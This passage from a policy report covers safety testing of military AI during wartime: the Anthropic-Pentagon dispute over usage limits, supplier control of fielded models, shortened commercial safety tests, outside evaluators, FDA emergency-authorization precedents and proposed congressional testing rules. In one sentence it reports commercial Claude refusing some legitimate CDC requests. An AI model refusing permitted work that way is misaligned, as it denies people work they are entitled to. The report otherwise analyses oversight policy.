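In practice the Pentagon has often been slower. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined GenAI.mil only on 31 August 2026, almost eight months after the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). Scientific American reported that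 the hardest part of such a change is reworking everything staff have built around the old model. An update from an existing supplier should be quicker than these changes, which involved new suppliers. But the Pentagon has not published how long updates take or which tests they go through.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Talks about adding it to GenAI.mil had begun the previous autumn, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

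Amodei told officials that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not safe for autonomous warfare or surveillance. Anthropic thought the model was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Its objection to surveillance was partly legal, since AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws did not anticipate. Both uses were banned in writing, but Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use.

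On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were contradictory, since the label implied that Claude endangered national security and using the Act implied that Claude was essential to it. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for mass domestic surveillance or entirely autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The dispute was therefore over who should have the right to decide on such uses.

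Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, hours before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

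Michael argued in writing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), the lawyer Joel Thayer defended the Pentagon, arguing that armed forces face too much uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, but it is a weak reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in non-military work.

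Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws:

- **8 April.** A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The judges weighed a financial loss to one company against interference with the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.
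- **27 August.** A district judge in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic had backdoor access to fielded models.
- **25 September.** The D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority held that a company can create a supply-chain risk without any bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. Anthropic could not alter a fielded model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions.
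- **13 October.** Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported it, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, reported.

The case was still open in November, and the label that the D.C. Circuit upheld remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed similar rulings before. The Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October.

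Anthropic suffered for acting on its test results, though nobody in this dispute asked it to test Claude less. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but it told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. Judge Henderson warned in dissent that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

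Other developers' reactions were mixed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 27 February that he shared Anthropic's limits. OpenAI signed its own classified contract within hours of the ban on Anthropic. That contract's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons leave room for interpretation. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic. Outsiders would have no way of knowing if a developer has since kept quiet about a weakness in its model to protect a contract.

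### Correcting a faulty model

In June 2026 Trump responded to the worry about suppliers with a general rule. Under NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security, agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a fielded AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this "through contractual clauses or other means". The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the main penalty is the loss of contracts.

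The rule improves safety by preventing suppliers from changing a model overnight, which would leave soldiers using an untested version. It also prevents them from switching off a system during a rescue.

The rule could also slow down a repair. Suppose a developer discovers that a model often invents coordinates when a document is badly scanned. It can withdraw the model from public sale that afternoon. To fix the military copy, it would have to:

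1. train a new model, because it can't patch a model like Claude as it would ordinary software;
2. tell the government about the fault and get approval for the replacement;
3. wait while the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the new model;
4. have it installed on each network that uses the old one.

The Pentagon can stop using the old model at any point, but it will do so only if officials know about the fault and take it seriously. If the model makes 20 dangerous errors a day, it will make 600 during a 30-day wait, compared with 60 during a three-day emergency review.

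Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 does not explicitly require suppliers to report faults, and it sets no deadline for the government to respond when they do. Its definition of "AI incident response" includes detecting, analysing and repairing malfunctions, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text. A classified annex may cover incident response. A simple contract clause could fill the gap by requiring the developer to report serious faults within a day and the government to decide within a few days whether to suspend the model.

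The rule changed little for Claude because Anthropic already could not access the models it had delivered. It matters more for models that a supplier runs on its own servers and can update at any time.

### Were companies already testing less?

Commercial competition can explain shorter safety tests even without pressure from the Pentagon. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had limited safety tests of GPT-4o to about a week to meet a launch date that May. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model. Testers had spent about six months on GPT-4, which came out in 2023. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release models before rivals did.

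OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. That is plausible, and a shorter test isn't always worse. But automation helps most with faults that testers already know how to look for. The Financial Times reported that, according to one GPT-4 tester, some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

Both reports came before the 30-day target and OpenAI's first large Pentagon contract, which it won in June 2025. They also concern general-purpose models for the public. If military demand had been the main cause, the cuts should have come later and been deepest in the versions built for the armed forces.

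Companies have also made exceptions for competition in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they promise to test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause. A rival's behaviour can trigger either clause without a war or an official waiver.

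In February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic also dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development. Despite the suspicious timing, the Pentagon had not asked for this change, and Anthropic refused its actual demand. The company said that pausing alone made little sense while competitors kept going.

The Pentagon was also a small customer. Its contract with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the roughly $14 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic reported in February 2026. It would have been odd to reduce testing of a main product for such a small share of sales, although the threat to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor put far more money at stake.

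### Outside evaluators and auditors

Several outside organisations gained access to AI developers in late 2026, which suggests that war was not steadily wearing down the developers' safety checks. In October Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, although it can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

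Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The government was therefore asking Anthropic for stronger safety checks while the Pentagon still excluded the company as a security risk.

It is too early to judge the results of these promises, and the commitments behind the audits are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. It is also unclear whether they or the embedded evaluators will see models on classified networks. An auditor could approve a company's tests for biological weapons without learning anything about how well its model ranks targets.

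### Which changes came from military demand?

Contract terms are the clearest case. Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause, set a deadline for it, and punished the company that refused. No commercial customer had the power to do that. The war itself also helped the government, since the D.C. Circuit judges cited the conflict in their April order as a reason not to intervene.

Military demand has also produced separate versions of models. Anthropic had supplied Claude Gov to national security users since March 2025. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, whereas the safeguard on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Some of this difference is sensible, because in 2025 the commercial model refused some legitimate requests from the CDC, the US public health agency. But a developer can't learn from scores it can't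 see, a problem Anthropic also had after the Minab strike. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon was deploying other frontier models tuned for military use.

The policy changes at OpenAI, Meta and Google are harder to attribute. Defence contracts and rivalry with China probably both contributed, but no wartime rule required any of the three companies to change its policies. Commercial competition is a much better explanation for the shorter tests and the escape clauses in safety frameworks.

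Competition also gave the Pentagon much of its power over Anthropic. At the February meeting, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. If every leading developer had kept the same two limits, he would have had to accept them, compel a company by law, or use a weaker model.

No published document shows a developer cutting a test because the Pentagon was waiting. According to *Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), the court-released emails between Amodei and Michael are about limits on use. To show that military demand had shortened a developer's tests, an investigator would need the dates when the company finished training each model, began and ended each test, and released the model. A run of shorter tests after January 2026 would suggest such an effect, particularly at the companies that sell most to the Pentagon. An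 internal message moving a release date to suit a military customer would be much stronger evidence.

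## Can an emergency exception be kept temporary?

American medicine has stricter rules for emergency exceptions than the Pentagon has for skipping AI tests. Congress and the courts developed many of the medical rules after disputes over drugs and vaccines that the armed forces gave to their own troops. Under these rules, the government stopped one exception after about 11 weeks but let others continue for years after the emergency ended.

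### The Gulf War waiver

US rules normally let people refuse an experimental drug. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon wanted to give troops two products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved for the purpose. One was pyridostigmine bromide, a pill that might make antidotes to the nerve agent soman work better. The other was a vaccine against botulinum toxin. The Pentagon argued that soldiers who refused protection could endanger their whole unit.

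Normal trials were not realistic, since nobody could ethically expose volunteers to nerve gas to see whether pyridostigmine worked. Doctors had prescribed the drug since the 1950s for a muscle disease, often at higher doses. That was useful evidence about safety, but it came from patients rather than healthy soldiers under stress in a desert.

In December 1990 the FDA issued a rule that let it waive consent when combat made consent "not feasible", and it granted waivers for a pill and a vaccine. A serviceman sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in *Doe v. Sullivan* in July 1991, after the war had ended. About 250,000 troops took the pills, and about 8,000 received the vaccine, which commanders had made voluntary.

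The waivers came with conditions, but the military often failed to hand out information sheets or record who had taken what. Many veterans later reported lasting pain, fatigue and memory problems. In 2008 a federal advisory committee concluded that the pills were one of the causes, while reviews by the Institute of Medicine found the evidence insufficient. Good records would have let researchers compare troops who took the pills with those who didn't.

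Congress tightened the rule in 1998 so that only the president could waive troops' consent to an experimental drug in a military operation. No president is publicly known to have done so. The political risk may be one reason, but the military also had less need for a waiver. In February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the FDA approved pyridostigmine against soman based on animal experiments and human safety data that researchers had gathered between the wars.

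### Anthrax and the first emergency use authorization

In 1998 the Pentagon began requiring troops to be vaccinated against anthrax. The vaccine had been licensed since 1970, so the military did not treat it as experimental. Six people sued, arguing that the licence did not cover inhaled anthrax, the form an enemy would probably use. By then hundreds of troops had refused the vaccine, and the military had court-martialled some of them.

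In October 2004 a federal judge ruled that the FDA had not followed the proper procedure when it decided that the anthrax vaccine's licence covered inhaled anthrax. He stopped the military from vaccinating troops without their consent or a presidential waiver.

Congress had recently created another option, the emergency use authorization, which allows the use of an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency, on weaker evidence than approval requires. The FDA issued the first one in January 2005, for the anthrax vaccine. Troops could now refuse the vaccine without punishment. The authorization expired in January 2006, a month after the FDA completed its ordinary review and found the vaccine effective against inhaled anthrax. Compulsory vaccination resumed for some troops in 2007.

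An emergency use authorization has six parts:

1. The health secretary declares that an emergency justifies such authorizations. The defence secretary can supply the underlying finding, for example that troops face a heightened risk of attack.
2. The FDA then decides for each product whether it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", and whether its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks.
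3. The FDA also has to find that there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.
4. Medical staff and recipients get a fact sheet that explains the risks and says that recipients can refuse. Only the president can take that choice away from troops.
5. The FDA sets conditions for monitoring the product and reporting harm.
6. The authorization ends when the health secretary ends the declaration, or earlier if the FDA revokes it.

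At first, a declaration lapsed after a year unless the health secretary renewed it. Congress removed that limit in 2013. The United States ended its COVID-19 public health emergency in May 2023, but a separate declaration kept emergency authorizations available, and the FDA did not revoke those for the main COVID-19 vaccines until August 2025. By then researchers had safety data from hundreds of millions of doses, so the long exception was not necessarily dangerous. But it outlasted the public health emergency by more than two years, partly because nobody had to renew it.

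### How well the FDA's rules worked against COVID-19

On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. President Trump had already promoted it. The evidence consisted of laboratory results and small studies. The best-known study, from France, compared 20 treated patients with 16 others but did not assign patients at random. It also left out six treated patients, including one who had died and three who had gone into intensive care.

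The RECOVERY trial, already under way in British hospitals, was a much better test. It assigned patients at random to different treatments or to usual care alone. Of the 1,561 patients who received hydroxychloroquine, 27% died within 28 days, compared with 25% of the 3,155 who received usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but there was no sign that the drug saved lives. The FDA revoked the drug's authorization on 15 June.

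The next day, RECOVERY's researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, did save lives. Among patients on ventilators, it cut deaths within 28 days from 41% to 29%. The researchers had enrolled their first patient nine days after drafting a plan. If British doctors had given every patient whichever drug looked promising, they would have found it much harder to learn that one drug worked and the other didn't.

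The FDA made a different mistake with blood tests for antibodies, which show whether someone has had the virus. In March 2020 it let companies sell these tests without an emergency authorization if they had checked the accuracy themselves. Many inaccurate tests reached the market. In May the FDA began to require authorization, and each test had to detect antibodies in at least 90% of people who had them and give a negative result for at least 95% of people who didn't.

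Where 5% of people had been infected, about half of the positive results from a test that only just met the minimum standard would have been wrong. This shows the limits of a minimum standard, and a target detector has a similar problem.

For vaccines, the FDA set the standard before the results came in. It wanted a vaccine to prevent at least 50% of cases and researchers to follow at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose. White House officials objected to the second condition, but the FDA published it anyway. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had more than 43,000 participants in two groups of about equal size. Eight people in the vaccine group fell ill, compared with 162 in the placebo group, so the vaccine prevented about

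1 − (8 ÷ 162) ≈ 95%

of cases. The FDA authorized it on 11 December 2020, three weeks after the companies applied. A week later it authorized Moderna's vaccine, after a trial with about 30,000 participants.

Critics thought even three weeks was too long. More than 2,000 Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day, and Britain had authorized the same vaccine nine days earlier. Faster authorization would probably have saved some lives, though far fewer than 2,000 a day, because doses were scarce at first.

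Monitoring later found a danger that the trials were too small to detect. In April 2021, American authorities paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder were reported among about 6.8 million doses. About 22,000 people had received the vaccine in its main trial, and a side effect that strikes one person in a million would almost certainly not appear in a group that size.

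### Comparing medical exceptions with military AI

The Pentagon has equivalents for some parts of this system but not others. The right-hand column below describes the waiver of senior review under Directive 3000.09, together with the Pentagon's ordinary testing rules:

| | Emergency use authorization | US military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Health secretary declares the emergency, FDA judges the product | Deputy secretary of defence decides both whether the need is urgent and whether to waive |
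| Minimum evidence | Product "may be effective" and benefits outweigh risks | "Sufficient confidence", with no pass mark |
| Alternatives | None that is adequate, approved and available | No such condition |
| Who is told | Medical staff and recipients | Congressional defence committees |
| Who monitors | Manufacturers, medical staff and the FDA | Mainly the programme that fielded the system |
| What ends it | End of the declaration, or revocation | No maximum length |

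The division of power in the first row would be the most useful part to copy, because a commander knows best how urgent the need is, while an independent tester can better judge whether the software works. This division wasn't enough in the case of hydroxychloroquine. The FDA's staff were under political pressure, and the standard "may be effective" was vague enough for them to authorize a useless treatment. The numerical standards for vaccines and antibody tests were harder to interpret loosely.

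Requiring officials to consider alternatives would also help. To field terminal guidance early, for example, they would have to compare it with fibre-optic drones as well as radio-controlled ones. For targeting software, the alternative may be a slower team of analysts. Officials would have to explain why that team was inadequate for each kind of target, including stationary ones such as buildings.

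Operators need something like the FDA's fact sheet, because they may otherwise assume that testers covered conditions that nobody tried. A single page could list the software version, the places and targets used in the trials, the known faults, and how to report a mistake. But the information sheets for pyridostigmine did little good when the military failed to hand them out, so someone should check that operators have received the page.

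### Where the comparison fails

A patient who takes a risky drug hopes to get better, but when an army uses a risky weapon, the army gets most of the benefit while bystanders who can't refuse may bear much of the risk. People killed by mistake can't report it, and survivors may not know which army or software was responsible. Consent is irrelevant for enemy soldiers whom the law of war allows an army to kill, but that law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

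Since 1996 the FDA has also allowed some medical trials on patients who cannot consent in life-threatening emergencies, such as people who arrive at a hospital unconscious after a car crash. Researchers must consult the community beforehand, publish their plans and have an independent committee monitor the data. The treatment must also have some prospect of directly benefiting the patients.

That last condition can't apply to someone a weapon kills by mistake, though civilians as a group could benefit from a more accurate weapon. The requirement for an independent committee could still apply. A civilian-harm specialist from outside the programme could represent people near the target and have the power to pause the system's use. Investigators could collect reports from relatives, hospitals and monitoring groups such as Airwars. This would be a poor substitute for consent, but much better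 than relying only on reports from the people who fired.

Software also changes more than a drug does. A vaccine keeps the same formula through millions of doses, while a drone may get new software over the same period. Publishing test results is also riskier for a weapon than for a vaccine, because an enemy could use a list of the camouflage that defeats a target detector. A government therefore has a good reason to keep some results secret, but a much weaker reason to hide whether anyone tested the system.

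### What Congress proposed in 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill on 10 June 2026. The bill would write the Pentagon's existing review process for autonomous weapons into law and add testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, would have to ensure that these systems work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapons would have to record how they selected their targets.

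The draft would also create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Most of this came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI, as the Arms Control Association notes, and the Senate Armed Services Committee also called for a department-wide system to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed". The draft largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, so its testing rules were a condition for using them rather than a step towards a ban.

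The House took a different approach. A May draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would make the Pentagon update its policy, including Directive 3000.09. The new policy would have to cover software that recommends or "materially influences" decisions about using force. That could include Maven, which the current directive mostly leaves out. The policy would also need rules for testing, human involvement and "rapid revalidation", which seems to mean quick new checks when a system changes. But the Pentagon would write those rules itself, so it could choose weak ones.

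The Senate's rules were not yet law in early December. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a bill passed by the full House with a Senate committee's draft. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December, appears to be a compromise between the two chambers, and both still had to pass it.

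The research and testing part of the December bill includes regional test centres, which the House committee wanted, and changes to an alternative testing route that also appeared in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). It does not include the Senate's incident repository or required tests for autonomous weapons. That alone doesn't show that negotiators dropped them, because both committees had grouped their main AI rules with cybersecurity.

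The same part of the bill would bar trainee pilots from flying the T-7, a new training jet, until testers have examined it and the Air Force has fixed its faults. So Congress is willing to forbid use before testing when American pilots are the ones at risk.

### A minimum test that nobody can waive

The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Mark Kelly on 4 June, proposes the firmest minimum requirement. It would bar the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human supervision until the director of operational test and evaluation had certified it. An independent team would have to try to fool the weapon with jamming, false signals and other tricks. The bill contains no waiver for urgent need. The Senate committee adopted substantial parts of it but kept the Pentagon's existing review process,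 which allows waivers.

Like senior review, Kelly's certificate would cover few of the systems used in current wars, because people choose or approve the targets for terminal guidance and Maven. DOT&E might also lack the staff to issue certificates, since the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If the office had too few testers, a compulsory certificate would either delay good weapons or become a formality.

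A minimum test can be small and still catch terrible systems. Suppose a drone that selects its own targets has to pass a civilian vehicle 30 times on a range, under varied conditions, without attacking it. If it wrongly attacks with probability p each time, the chance that the test exposes the problem is

1 − (1 − p)³⁰

| Chance of a wrong attack per encounter | Chance that the test exposes it |
|---|---|
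| 20% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 1% | 26% |

A trial of thirty encounters with civilian vehicles could fit into a few days. It would screen out a drone that attacks one civilian vehicle in ten, but would usually pass one that attacks one in 100. The army would need a larger test before sending the second drone into a town. The trial should also include real military targets, since a drone that never attacks anything would otherwise get a perfect score.

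Kelly would give DOT&E 18 months to publish test standards for AI in autonomous weapons. That is a long time in a war where drones can become outdated in three months. DOT&E could publish a short first version much sooner, as the FDA did for antibody tests, and improve it later.

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive this, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. The minimum might help an operator who faces many proposals. But the Israeli officer who checked Lavender's names spent 20 seconds on each, four times ARI's minimum, and felt that he added nothing. A minimum time is easy to enforce, but it doesn't give the operator the information needed to spot a mistake.

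### Making exceptions expire

If an emergency exception has an expiry date, use of the untested system stops unless somebody asks to continue, so the system doesn't stay in use just because nobody has objected.

Officials can renew emergency exceptions out of habit. Under a 1976 law, a US national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. Some of those renewals may have been justified, but the annual deadline did not keep the emergency short.

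Renewing an emergency exception should require new evidence and approval from someone other than the official who asked for it. The permission could be limited to a particular software version, type of target, area and period, such as version 4 against armoured vehicles in open country for 90 days. If no new test results arrived by the deadline, the unit could still use the system where no civilians remain, but not near a town. This would make soldiers less likely to lose a useful weapon in the middle of a battle because test results were late.

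Lawmakers also need to say what happens to equipment that entered service under the exception. If Ukraine closed its faster approval route after the war, its army would still have large numbers of drones that had never been through full trials. The army could test a sample of each model before peacetime use and scrap the models that failed.

Kelly's bill calls for new tests after any "significant software update or change in operational environment", so a certificate would in effect expire when either occurred. Developers might then delay a safety repair to avoid the extra work. To reduce that risk, automated checks on recorded scenes could cover every update within hours, with field trials only for updates that affect how the software recognises or chooses targets.

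### Testing after fielding

Some tests can wait until a system is in use, as long as someone has the money and authority to run them. The best time to secure both is before the army depends on the system. ARI warns that weapons programmes gain supporters as they grow, and that armed forces adapt their methods to the equipment they have. An official who finds a fault a year later may have to argue against both the manufacturer and the units that use the weapon.

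A contract could let the buyer withhold part of the payment until independent testers had issued at least a classified report. If the testers could not get the equipment or data they needed, the emergency permission would lapse on its expiry date. A missed test would then be a problem for the supplier and the programme, which have the most influence over whether testing happens.

The proposed incident repository would help testers find faults that range trials had not covered. Kelly modelled his version on the aviation system that has let American pilots report mistakes confidentially since 1976. Operators could report problems without fear of reprisal, and they would have to report any case in which software selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked the target. These near misses are valuable because they are likely to be more common than wrong strikes and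 the operator survives to describe them.

The repository would still miss mistakes nobody noticed, so investigators would also need to check a random sample of strikes. Kelly's bill would give Congress two classified briefings a year on the reports. Lawmakers could compare the number of reported incidents with the number of uses, though a higher rate might only mean that operators had become more willing to report.

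### Preparing tests before a war

RECOVERY's organisers could start within nine days partly because Britain already had a national health service with research staff in its hospitals. Armed forces could similarly prepare by keeping ranges where jamming is legal, stocks of decoy vehicles, and recordings, made in several countries, that developers have never seen. They could also train officers from ordinary units to take part in trials at short notice. These preparations would not delay a weapon in wartime, and would still be useful if the next war involved different technology.

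Congress has already supported parts of this approach. LawAI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* notes that the defence act for fiscal 2026 had provisions on digital "sandboxes" for AI and on a framework for assessing AI models. The House Armed Services Committee wanted a directory of every test site in the country that the Pentagon could use, completed within 180 days of the new act. Officials choosing places for regional centres would have to consider whether the area suits realistic threats and conditions. The December House bill also provides for special corridors for testing small drones.

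These facilities could make short tests far more informative, but a commander could still skip testing at a nearby range if the rules allowed it. Preparation works best together with a required minimum test, because having ranges and staff ready makes that test quick enough to require.

### Would these rules cost lives in a war of survival?

Ukraine in the spring of 2022 is a hard case for a testing rule that allows no waivers. Russian columns were close to Kyiv, and some Ukrainian soldiers dropped grenades from camera drones because they had few better weapons. Such a rule would have forbidden this until someone had run a trial, but the soldiers would probably have ignored it, and nobody would have recorded what they did. That would be worse than an open waiver, because investigators can't learn from uses they don't know about.

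ARI, which supports limits on autonomous weapons, accepts that autonomy is most useful when jamming cuts the link to the operator. A delay in fielding autonomous drones can then leave a unit with no working drones. ARI adds that an unintended attack is also most dangerous during jamming, because nobody can call it off. Jamming therefore strengthens the case both for having the weapon and for testing it first.

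A minimum test therefore has to be short. If an army loses 50 people a month for lack of a system, a three-day delay for trials leads to about five deaths. The trials would still save lives on average if they had a one in 50 chance of preventing a fault that would kill more than 250 people. A trial also saves soldiers when it shows that a weapon doesn't work, because they can stop carrying it into battle and the army can spend the money on a better one. In the earlier comparison, a short test also led to fewer deaths than either immediate use or a full test.

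This reply depends on having a test range, testers and a few days, so it fails if tanks are arriving that afternoon. For such cases, a law could let a commander use an untested system for 72 hours against an attack already under way, provided that testers started work on another copy at once. Commanders should have to report each use and get approval from outside the unit for a second 72 hours, because a unit under constant attack could otherwise keep renewing the exception for the whole war.

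National survival justifies only some wartime shortcuts. The argument was strong for Ukraine, and Israeli leaders believed it applied to them after 7 October 2023. It is weak for the war in Iran, which endangered American soldiers but not the existence of the United States. An interceptor that protects a city from drones needs less testing for harm to people than software that ranks houses to bomb. If lawmakers let the minimum test vary with the danger to bystanders, the most urgent defensive systems could often pass within days.
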